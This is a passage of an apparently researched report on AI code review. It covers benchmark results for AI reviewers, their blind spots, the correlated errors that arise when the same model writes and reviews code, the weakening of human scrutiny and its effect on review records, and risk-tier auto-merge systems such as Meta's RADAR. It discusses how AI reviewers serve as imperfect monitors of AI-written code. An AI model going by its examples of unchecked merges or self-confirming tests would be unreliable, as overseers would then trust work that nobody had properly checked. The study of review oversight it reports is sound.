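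Scores from early 2026 are therefore out of date, and some of the tests behind them were also less suitable. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), from March, turned human reviewers' comments into executable tests, and the review tools available at the time found about 40% of the issues. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), from the same month, counted a finding as confirmed only if a human reviewer had raised the same issue and it would have led to the same kind of change. If an AI found a real bug that the human reviewers had overlooked, the finding could be rated "plausible" at best.

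Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, yet the judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool by its comments would have thought it was working well, because the comments don't show which bugs it missed.

The models also perform worse on private code. When Yang, He and colleagues repeated their test on 800 pull requests from two very large codebases at one company, performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

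Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Clinton doesn't say how many incidents there were or how engineers decided that a bug would have been caught. A third is about half of Claude Opus 5's score on bugs that got past review, but the incident bugs were probably harder, since each had survived the company's other checks and then done enough damage to count as an incident.

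### Facts outside the changed files

One of the flaws in SecPRBench was in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A WebAssembly module can import tables of data and define its own. After a change to Wasmtime, one function took a table number that counted only the defined tables, but one of its callers still passed a number that counted the imported ones too. In a module with two imported tables, a request for the first defined table would have fetched the third defined table. A reviewer can't see this from the changed lines alone, because how the caller counts depends on code the pull request did not touch.

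The best-documented misses by AI reviewers are bugs that aren't visible in the changed lines or whose causes span several files. In CRBugBench, the odds that an AI found a bug were about 2.6 times higher if the bug was visible in the changed lines, after allowing for the size of the change and other factors. In SecPRBench, the eight models' combined recall fell from about 70% for flaws caused by code in one file to under 40% for flaws whose cause was spread over five or more.

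AI reviewers usually open the right file but often miss the bug in it. Yang, He and colleagues tested six leading models, which opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. Yang, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. In 68% of misses, the AI had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw.

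For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later free, so the program could keep using that memory after freeing it. All eight models reported something in that file. Four said the program never freed the memory, which is close to the opposite, and the three GPT models called the line a logic error. A developer who trusted these explanations would have fixed the wrong thing, but one who investigated any of the reports might have noticed the real flaw, so strict scoring probably understates how useful the reports are.

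Some wrong diagnoses happen because the AI believes what the author says the code does. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, both the description and a code comment explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

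### Knowledge that the team never wrote down

Suppose the online shop from the postcode example has two functions that calculate a price, `get_price` and `get_price_with_tax`. Two years ago the team agreed to stop using `get_price` because it ignores a tax rule, but nobody recorded the decision and forty old calls remain. A pull request now adds another. An AI reviewer that searches the codebase will find the forty existing calls and have no reason to object, but an engineer who was part of the decision would know why the new call is wrong.

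Engineers interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that AI misses important context more often in codebases that mix old and new patterns. In the accompanying survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. Missing project knowledge made AI comments wrong at least half the time according to 32% of respondents, and 28% said the same of missing code or documentation from outside the pull request. These last two figures measure incorrect comments rather than missed bugs, but a reviewer that lacks a fact could easily make both mistakes.

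AI reviewers perform worse on a company's private code than on open-source projects, which also suggests that they lack unwritten knowledge, though less clearly. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company's codebases were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, but that difference explains just 20% of the performance gap. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that the models also lack specialist knowledge about the company's products, which would not have been in their training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the models that knowledge. The explanation that AI reviewers lack unwritten knowledge therefore rests mostly on what practitioners say.

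### Correct code for the wrong problem

Some of the shop's customers live in countries without postcodes and cannot check out because the page requires one. The support team reports that customers abroad cannot get past the postcode box. An engineer assumes that they are typing in lower case and has a coding agent write the fix. The agent's code is correct, the tests pass, and the description accurately says that the change makes the page accept lower-case postcodes, but the customers who complained still cannot check out.

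An AI reviewer that compares the code with the description will find nothing wrong. A colleague who had read the complaints might ask why the author thought capitals were the problem.

Benchmarks built from bugs cannot measure this kind of miss, because the code has no bug. The closest evidence compares how often human and AI reviewers ask questions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. When people reviewed code written by people, 31% of their opening comments sought to understand the change, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect, and they very rarely asked the author anything.

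This doesn't prove that AI reviewers overlook changes that solve the wrong problem. A reviewer could report "this does not solve the problem in the ticket" as a defect, and one with access to the support team's messages might well do so. But a reviewer that has only the author's description and asks no questions cannot discover that the author misunderstood the problem.

### Something that should be there and is not

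This function cancels an order in the shop:

```python
def cancel_order(order):
    order.status = "cancelled"
    order.save()
    send_email(order.customer, "Your order is cancelled")
```

Each line is correct, but none of them returns the items to stock, so every cancellation leaves the shop with goods on its shelves that its website lists as sold out. To notice this, the reviewer has to work out what a complete cancellation involves and compare the function with that.

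Missing tests are an easier omission to count. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, the engineering manager Cate (2026) had AI agents derive 57 checks from reviewers' past comments on one open-source project and apply them to about 500 pull requests that the project had merged since the start of September 2026. Human reviewers had raised 9% of the cases of missing tests, and the project's AI review bots added little, bringing the total to 14%. The bots helped more on questions of judgement, such as how the code handles simultaneous operations, where they lifted the share raised from 43% to 75%.

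These findings come from one project, and AI agents decided what counted as missing. The omissions may also not have mattered much. Cate traced 345 of the issues that no reviewer had raised, and later bug fixes touched 20 of them, compared with about 17 expected for any new code of that size. However, the follow-up lasted two to 42 days, which is short for judging whether a missing test matters, because a test is most useful when someone changes the code much later.

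AI reviewers can find omissions if something in the project shows what should be there. On one CRBugBench task, Claude Opus 5 installed the tools for building GitExtensions, a Windows program, and proved that the finished package lacked a library file. The omission in the shop's cancellation function, which doesn't put items back in stock, would be harder to find unless the codebase contained a similar function that does, perhaps for returns.

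### Faults that appear only under load or between services

When a customer places an order, the shop runs this code:

```python
stock = read_stock(item)
if stock > 0:
    write_stock(item, stock - 1)
    confirm_order(customer, item)
```

The code works as long as customers order one at a time. If two customers order the last item at the same moment, both requests can read a stock of 1 before either writes 0, and the shop sells the same item twice. A test with one customer will always pass, and the live site will also work on a quiet day.

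SecPRBench contains ten flaws that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. In ordinary reviews, none of the eight models found more than six of them. Claude Opus 5.5 found all ten when it ran inside Defending Code, a security-review system from Anthropic that cost about ten times as much per review. So the model could recognise these flaws, but the ordinary review did not search thoroughly enough to find them all. Ten flaws are too few to say how much the more thorough review helps.

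AI reviewers also seldom run the code they review. In CRBugBench, agents used about 8% of their steps to run code and 75% to read and search. Running code more often would help with some bugs, but not with those that appear only when thousands of customers use the system, because test environments don't normally reproduce those conditions.

Faults between services are similar. If the shop sends a parcel's weight in grams and the courier's system reads it as kilograms, each side's code is consistent on its own. A reviewer has to see both sides to notice the mismatch, as with Claude Code's forgetfulness bug, which Claude Opus 4.7 found once it had the other relevant repositories. Clinton says Anthropic is also introducing continuous AI scans of its staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing, to look for places where one service's code relies on wrong assumptions about another.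 This is one company's account, and no benchmark yet measures how often AI reviewers miss such faults.

### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

Suppose the courier's system quotes delivery prices in pence, but a model has wrongly learned that it quotes them in pounds. The model writes code for the shop that treats a reply of 450 as £450. It also writes a test with an imitation courier that replies in pounds, so the test passes. If a second copy of the model reviews the pull request, it is likely to make the same assumption, in which case both the code and the test will match what it expects.

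It is reasonable to worry that an AI reviewing its own code may miss its own mistakes, and this arrangement is common. When an AI reviewed a coding agent's work in the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, it was reviewing its own code 94% of the time. Direct evidence of the problem is harder to find. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) collects earlier experiments that suggest AI models share errors. In one, a model revising hardware designs accepted mistakes made by the model that wrote the designs. In another, errors in AI-written tests clustered together, while human errors were widely spread. But none of these experiments had a model write code and then review it with nothing else to check it against.

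In OpenAI's test of its reviewer on known problems, reported by Trębacz and colleagues in December 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex consistently found a smaller share of the problems in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The gap was larger when the reviewer had less computation. Shared blind spots could explain this, since the same model writes and reviews the code, or Codex's code may be harder to check or contain different kinds of bugs.

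Trębacz and colleagues state that the test contains only problems people had already confirmed. This limit matters even more here because those problems came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer. The measured gap therefore comes entirely from bugs that an AI reviewer had found at least once. The test leaves out any bug that OpenAI's models cannot detect, and those bugs matter most for this worry.

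Having another company's model review the code should help with mistakes that are peculiar to one model, but different companies' models also make some of the same mistakes. Of the 265 flaws in SecPRBench, 23 were missed by all eight models, which came from five companies. That is far more than if their misses had been independent. Yang, He and colleagues pooled three reviews of each pull request in CRBugBench. The pooled reviews found 60.8% of the bugs when GPT-5.6 sol wrote all three and 59.8% when three different models wrote one each. Using different models brought no advantage there, though this was not a test of models reviewing their own code.

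A second review by the same model can turn up something new. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured an overlap of only 52.2% between the findings of reviews by the same model. Repeating a review helps if the model overlooked something the first time, but not if the error comes from a false assumption, such as that the courier charges in pounds. Anthropic gives each of its review agents a narrow focus, and Clinton says that the agents therefore do not share biases and blind spots. A narrow focus should keep an agent from spreading its attention too thinly, but if all the agents run on Claude, they presumably still share its false assumptions.

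### What developers do with AI suggestions

Benchmarks measure whether an AI reviewer finds a particular bug, but they show little about how developers treat its other comments. Zhong and colleagues studied suggestions that included replacement code, and found that developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 from AI reviewers and 56.5% of 25,673 from people. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the code's author then changed the same line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the change was still there after the merge.

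The gap is large, but adoption is an imperfect sign of correctness, as it was for OpenAI's reviewer. The researchers looked at 383 AI suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted. These were the most common reasons developers didn't adopt them.

| Why developers did not adopt the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem in another way | 24.0% |
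| The suggestion was unnecessary, or the code already handled it | 16.4% |
| Someone said they had fixed it, but no matching change exists | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred a different approach or style | 10.2% |

In nearly a quarter of these cases, the AI's suggestion led the developer to fix something but was still counted as a failure. If the sample were typical of all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of AI suggestions would be wrong, far fewer than the 83% that went unadopted. The sample may not be typical, because it includes only suggestions that someone answered, and at least 85% of the conversations that an AI started ended with its first comment. Developers who did not reply may have disagreed, fixed the problem, or never read the comment.

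Human reviewers also choose their suggestions more carefully. They offered replacement code in 20.8% of the conversations they started, while AI reviewers did so in 56.6%. In their most successful suggestions, human reviewers shared knowledge of the project, such as a class's new name, and developers adopted 75.8% of those. AI reviewers hardly ever made such suggestions.

Adoption can also overstate how useful a review is, since a developer may accept a bad suggestion. A better test is whether the program works better after the review than before. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses this test on competition programming problems and counts the bugs a review fixes separately from the ones it introduces.

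Adopted AI suggestions also left the code slightly larger and more complicated. Each one added an average of 0.24 lines, compared with 0.09 for a human suggestion. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program, rose by an average of 0.04 after an AI suggestion and fell by 0.06 after a human one. These changes are tiny, and some added complexity is legitimate, because a check for an unusual input creates a new path. Still, they suggest that AI reviewers seldom propose simplifying code. These findings describe the tools of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

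In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from coding agents. Teams merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. To measure how much of the automated feedback was useful, the researchers examined the 98 pull requests in the first group that teams had closed without merging. They looked for comments containing keywords for serious matters such as crashes, security holes and design problems. In 60.2% of these pull requests, such comments made up no more than 30% of the total.

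The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to teams abandoning pull requests, but their evidence does not establish this. They did not calculate the same ratio for merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. Teams may also leave a pull request to the bots because they have already lost interest in it. Several of the "code review agents" were security scanners, and GitHub's scanner alone accounted for 36 of the 98 pull requests, so the results are weaker evidence about AI reviewers than they seem.

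### What AI finds and people overlook

Nearly all the flaws in SecPRBench had entered widely used software despite the projects' own checks. Grok 4.6 found 207 of the 265. This does not show that it reviews code better than the people who worked on those projects, because the test consists almost entirely of flaws they had let through.

CRBugBench allows a fairer comparison because it includes both bugs that human reviewers caught and bugs they missed. Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the first group and caught nearly two-thirds of the second. Human reviewers' odds of spotting code that would be hard to maintain were about 2.7 times the AI's, but their odds of spotting severe bugs were less than half the AI's. They were also worse at spotting faults that make software unreliable.

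Yang, He and colleagues estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The people's share is 50% because the researchers took half of the test's bugs from human reviews. The AI catches 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. On a real team, the proportions would depend on how many bugs its reviewers normally catch.

The estimate also leaves out the work of reading the AI's other comments. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per pull request, and the test does not show how many of the findings that didn't match the known bug were real problems. More importantly, the 50% comes from people who mostly reviewed without an AI. The total would be lower if they read less closely when they had one.

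## Do people still read changes closely when an AI reviews them too?

As an invented example, suppose a batch of pull requests contains 100 faults, an AI reviewer misses 40% of them, and a human reviewer working alone misses 50%. If the two miss faults independently, the person catches half of the 40 that the AI missed, and 20 get past both. But someone who sees the AI's comments first may look mainly at the code it commented on. If that person misses 80% of the faults the AI missed, 32 get past both.

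| | Independent misses | Reviewer follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the AI finds | 60 | 60 |
| Faults the person finds that the AI also found | 30 | 42 |
| Faults the person finds that the AI missed | 20 | 8 |
| Faults that escape both | 20 | 32 |

The person finds 50 faults in both cases, so a count of what each reviewer found would show no change.

Human and AI reviewers will inevitably miss some of the same bugs, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find. Human reviewers had missed half of all the bugs in CRBugBench, but about 64% of the bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed. Most of those reviewers had worked without an AI, so its comments can't have influenced them. The question is how much more the misses overlap when people see an AI's comments.

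### Experiments on where reviewers look

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment. The researchers planted problems in short Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers passed off as an AI's work.

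| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average number the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median time | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

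GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, the two together would have found about 71%. They found 50%, so the developers missed roughly 86% of the problems GPT-4 had missed. This figure is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that the 80% in the invented example is plausible.

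The problems that GPT-4 missed may have been harder to find, but the comments also suggest that its reviews steered people's attention. Developers who started from those reviews reported more problems in total, yet as a group they commented on fewer different lines, because they kept returning to the places GPT-4 had flagged. Developers who started without a review commented on a wider range of lines, and 263 of the 484 lines they commented on drew no comment from anyone in the other two groups. If a team assigns two people to a risky change and both start from the same AI review, the second person is likely to add less.

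The developers judged the AI's comments for themselves. They dropped about a tenth of GPT-4's comments, and those who had the complete list still spent time checking it. The AI reviews saved no time, although the differences in the table are too small and variable to show that they made reviewing slower.

The experiment was small and used GPT-4, a much weaker reviewer than current models. Many of GPT-4's extra comments were about trivial issues. The programs were also short and unfamiliar to the reviewers, whereas a reviewer at work usually knows the system and will have to deal with the result. A better AI reviewer leaves fewer faults for a person to miss, but it also gives that person more reason to stop checking the code.

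Other people's comments can usefully direct a reviewer's attention. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 85 participants in which seeing existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 participants, people were more likely to find a bug if it was in one of the first files they saw.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether people review code differently when they are told that an AI wrote it. The study tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool, and each passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. Participants looked at labelled code for longer. On a complex 25-line passage, the label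 added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. Many participants said that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't show this. Shorter jumps across the code are a sign of more detailed reading, and the jumps were the same length with and without the label.

The extra time may still have been useful, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked looking longer at faulty code to finding more bugs. Their own experiment did not measure how many bugs people found. They also describe another earlier experiment in which reviewers who believed a change was machine-made shifted their gaze from the code to its tests.

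*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta of a tool that wrote a fix for each comment a reviewer made. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, apparently because they felt responsible for checking them. Meta then collapsed the fixes so that reviewers had to open them to see them, and the delay disappeared. Reviewers had evidently been reading the fixes, and presumably skipped many of them once they were collapsed.

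None of these later experiments repeats the 2024 one with a current AI reviewer. In October 2026, the CRBugBench paper by Yang and colleagues still cited that experiment for how AI reviews redirect people's attention. That month, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) called for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily. It is therefore unknown how strongly today's AI reviewers redirect people's attention.

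### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft give the broadest account of how reviewers experience their work. They interviewed 24 developers at one multinational software company, choosing most of them because they had commented on more pull requests than almost anyone else there. Then, in July and August 2026, they surveyed a random sample of people at the company who had recently commented on a pull request. They received 2,590 usable responses, from about 9% of those invited.

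Developers who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding compared how they review code now with how they did then. About 240 to 320 people answered each question.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often |
|---|---|---|
| My reviewing has shifted to higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that changes address the right problem | 56% | 15% |
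| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| I spent extra time understanding poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% |

The shift to design and intent has both welcome and unwelcome causes. Some interviewees trusted an AI reviewer to remove small faults, which freed them to think about the design. Others could no longer look at everything because there were too many changes, in which case it's possible that nobody checked for small faults.

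Reviewers also now do some work that used to happen before review. A coding agent can build a prototype so quickly that some authors no longer talk through a design before they have the code. The reviewer then first sees the design in the pull request and has to judge it and the code together.

Authors who can't explain their changes make close reading harder. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers often have to ask what a change is for. Asking helps only if the author knows the answer. One interviewee described asking an author why they had done something and being told that "AI just did this and I left it like that". Another used to read a reliable colleague's code more lightly, but now felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

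Most of these questions are about the effects of AI-written code, so the answers can't show that AI *reviewers* made people less thorough. In a separate part of the survey about AI review, 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. More than half (57%) had used AI comments on a pull request to understand it or to guide their attention, which is the behaviour that Tufano and colleagues observed. But 89% had checked whether such comments were valid, and 78% thought AI had made their reviews better, against 4% who thought it had made them worse. These answers are compatible, because a review can catch more faults even if the person contributes less to it. Respondents reported helpful remedies for most of the problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

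People are poor judges of how carefully they read, as Khojah and colleagues' participants showed, and these respondents were comparing the present with their memory of several years ago. For the question about thoroughness, they also had to judge whether a review fell short of what they *wanted*. Someone who has become more wary of AI-written code may want to read more closely than before, and so fall short more often without reading any less.

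### How shallow reading could lead to shallower reading

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to explain how AI changes the way people review code. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads and filtered out those that were not about code review. A language model labelled the claims in a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026. The researchers used these labels to build a causal theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

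Much of the theory depends on *review depth*, which is how closely a reviewer reads a change and how many kinds of problem they look for. Agents produce code faster than people can read it. This raises the *review load*, the amount of reviewing work that reaches people relative to the time they have for it, so they skim. A heavy load also makes them less willing to do the job well. AI-written code tends to look clean and conventional, and reviewers are less careful when code looks professional. But reviewers who distrust AI-written code read it more closely.

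Shallow reading then adds to comprehension debt, which makes later reviews worse. Suppose the reviewer of the postcode fix skims it and never learns that delivery prices depend on converting postcodes to capitals. Months later, an agent adds a page for saved addresses that skips the conversion. A reviewer who had read the first change closely would probably recognise the problem. The reviewer who skimmed it has to work out how the shop's code handles postcodes before judging the new page. They may not have time for that, so they are more likely to skim again. They also get less practice at close reading, so they improve at it more slowly.

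Agarwal and colleagues also propose that a greater focus on design and intent, the shift Newman and colleagues found, raises comprehension debt even when reviewers pay close attention. One practitioner they quote said, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish".

In the model of Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, a reviewer has to link a change's purpose to its code, which helps explain why this could happen. Someone who reviews only the intent of the postcode fix can learn why the shop should accept lower-case postcodes and agree that converting them is sensible. But they won't know where the conversion happens or that delivery prices depend on it, so they would struggle to repair the change even after thinking hard about it.

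This may be a reasonable trade. The rule that the shop converts every postcode on arrival will outlast any particular line of code, and a team can look up the line when it needs to. A reviewer with time to learn only one of the two is probably better off learning the rule. The danger is that the reviewer then assumes the code follows the rule without checking.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the theory but did not test any of its links. Their documents record what practitioners believe and over-represent vocal early adopters. Some come from companies promoting their products, and some may have been written by AI. A claim that appears in hundreds of blog posts may also come from a few people whose work the other bloggers have read. The survey by Newman and colleagues agrees with the theory on several points, but it too records what developers believe. The eye-tracking experiment offers mixed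 support for the link between scepticism and depth, since people looked longer at code they thought an AI had written but did not scan it in more detail.

The theory is untested, but it helps in interpreting records of reviews. A reviewer may approve a change quickly and without comment because they are skilled, the change is easy, they trust a good AI reviewer, or they did not read the code. These cases all look the same on GitHub, but they have very different effects on what the team knows.

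### Why the GitHub records disagree

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular open-source projects. They found no visible human review on 84% of them. Of the total, 20,621 had no review at all and 7,625 had only AI review, while people alone reviewed 1,316 and people and AIs both reviewed 4,034. Among the pull requests with any review, this makes 58.8% AI only, 10.1% human only and 31.1% mixed. (The paper's text gives 40.34% for the mixed group, which would take the total above 100%.)

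The 84% is less alarming when compared with the figures for human-written code. In projects that had both kinds, people visibly took part in the review of 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone who gives an instruction like that may have read the code closely, or may only have seen that a test failed.

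The study also appears to miss much of the human review that took place. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, even if someone had approved it without commenting. They analysed 39,122 comments. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied the same pull requests and took people's responses from three of the dataset's tables. One table holds exactly 39,122 comments, and the other two hold 28,875 reviews and 26,868 review comments. The matching totals suggest that Duma and colleagues left out the other two tables. If so, they missed the places where formal approvals and line-by-line criticism would normally appear.

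Codex may account for much of the low rate. Watanabe and colleagues found that its pull requests closed after a median of about a minute (0.02 hours), and that projects merged 82.6% of them. GitHub Copilot's pull requests closed after a median of 13 hours, and projects merged 43%. A minute leaves little time for review on GitHub, but the record doesn't show whether the person who asked Codex for the change read it carefully, or at all, before opening the pull request.

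Agarwal and colleagues examined the histories of 2,860 open-source projects up to February 2026 and found that human review of agent-written pull requests had become more common. In mid-2025, projects merged over half of these pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Projects seem to have merged agents' code unchecked at first and later brought it into their usual review process.

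Much of the conflict between these two studies arises because they cover different periods and count different pull requests. The reviews that Duma and colleagues analyzed end in July 2025, when unreviewed merges were still common. Their 84% also covers every pull request an agent opened, including those that projects rejected or ignored, while Agarwal and colleagues' trend covers only merged ones. The later figures are the better guide to how open-source projects now treat agents' code, but they show only that a person took part in the review, and that person may have asked the agent for the change.

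### Who counts as the second reader?

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The next figures are averages over the whole period, with every project weighted equally, so the shares without human review are higher than the 12% and 14% above.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
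| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the person who invoked the agent reviewed 25.4% of agent-written pull requests, while someone other than the author reviewed 48.0% of human-written ones. Independent review is therefore about half as common for agents' code.

But one could also call the agent the author. The person who invoked it then counts as an independent reviewer, because they did not write the code. Adding the 40.1% to the 25.4% gives 65.5%, so under this definition the same data show more independent review for agents' code than for people's.

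The first definition is clearly better for spreading knowledge. When one person asks an agent for a change and then checks the result, only that person has had reason to understand the change, and they know less about the code than someone who wrote it by hand.

Whether the person who invoked the agent can find faults in its code is less clear-cut. They didn't write the code, so they may well notice a wrong condition, but they are less likely to notice that they asked for the wrong thing. The engineer who thought customers abroad were typing postcodes in lower case, when those customers had no postcodes, could read every line of the agent's fix and still approve it.

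### Do reviewers relax with practice?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were hardly reading the pull requests they reviewed. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in open-source projects during the first seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

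Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserves more trust, given in to a growing backlog, or started approving by habit. The researchers favour habit because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if those people had only come to trust the agents, they would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

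That argument wrongly treats comments as a measure of how closely people read. A reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong will approve it without commenting. Better code would therefore produce both trends, and all four agents that Yu and colleagues compared received updates in 2025, which may have improved their code.

There is good reason to doubt that better code fully explains the rise in approvals. Approvals rose with the number of agent-written changes a person had reviewed, but hardly at all with the date. If the agent had improved, new and experienced reviewers should both have approved more of its changes. But experienced reviewers may also get better code, because they are often the ones who assign the agent's work and may learn which tasks it handles well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly. Their results don't establish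 habituation, but they are consistent with it and give teams a reason to check for it.

Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer agent-written changes go unreviewed, which they describe as the opposite of the previous finding. Both could easily be true, since more of these changes may now have a human reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of pull request between early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate for changes with no sign of AI use fell to about the same level as the rate for AI-written changes. Over the same period, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. If the amount of reviewed code grew at the same rate, comments per line would have fallen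 by almost two-thirds even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever, but each line gets less of their attention.

### What happened when teams added an AI reviewer

The clearest case of AI review displacing human review comes from a company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of its pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human reviews also became thinner. Human review declined across the company, not just for AI-written changes. Those changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, and after the mandate they received about 9% more human comments. The decline was partly deliberate, since the company later began sending some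 changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The AI reviewer and the extra code arrived together, so the company's figures can't show which of them caused people to drop out of review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the AI reviewer's effect by comparing open-source maintainers who had started using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with others who had not yet started. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left about 14% more comments on each. An AI reviewer therefore doesn't always cause people to drop out. But more activity doesn't necessarily mean closer reading, and some of the extra comments may have been about the AI's remarks.

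These two cases may differ because each team chose a different use for its AI reviewer. A company with an output target can let AI review replace human review, while maintainers responsible for a public project may treat AI comments as more feedback to deal with.

Projects also seem to choose which kinds of change to leave unread. Among projects that merged some changes without human review, Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written bug fixes went unreviewed 25% of the time, refactorings (which reorganise code without altering what it does) 41%, and tests 69%. The rates for human-written changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. Although a faulty test can't break the product itself, reviewers who skim a change often rely on its tests, and if an agent wrote those too, there may be no one who knows what they check.

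## Which changes can be merged without a person reading them?

A team that reads its agents' bug fixes but not their tests is already informally sorting changes by risk. Some companies now have written rules for this. They divide changes into *risk tiers* by how much harm a fault could do, and give each tier a different amount of human review. Changes in the lowest tier can reach users without anyone having read them.

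### Placing a change in a tier

A 2026 O'Reilly article proposes two tiers of review. In the top tier, someone reads every line. In the lower tier, someone looks over the design without reading every line. Three questions decide where a change belongs. Does it directly control access, money or the integrity of data? Would a bug take the service down for more than 15 minutes? Can the team undo the change without manual work? The article says a yes to any of these usually puts the change in the top tier, though for the third question it must mean a no. The thresholds are starting points, since a trading system might not tolerate one minute of downtime while an overnight batch job could survive 16 hours.

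To answer these questions and put a change in the right tier, a team needs some of the same knowledge that people get from reading changes. Someone who sees only the dozen lines of the postcode fix would say that it doesn't control access or money, is very unlikely to take the shop down, and is easy to undo. They would have to know that delivery prices depend on the postcode to realise that a mistake could stop some customers from ordering at all. Teams can't rely on the size of a change instead, as Anthropic found with the one-line change that would have stopped a live service from authenticating anyone.

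In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of reviewers asked how they coped with the volume of reviews said they assess a pull request's risk to decide how much attention to give it. Formal risk tiers let a team make that judgement once, in advance, for everyone.

### How RADAR sorts changes at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a tier system. It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which reviews changes and merges the ones that pass every check. A change that fails any check goes to a person. Meta built RADAR because its code was growing faster than people could review it.

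RADAR first sorts changes by who or what made them, because the rules differ.

| Who or what made the change | What Meta vets in advance | Risk threshold | Does an AI read each change? |
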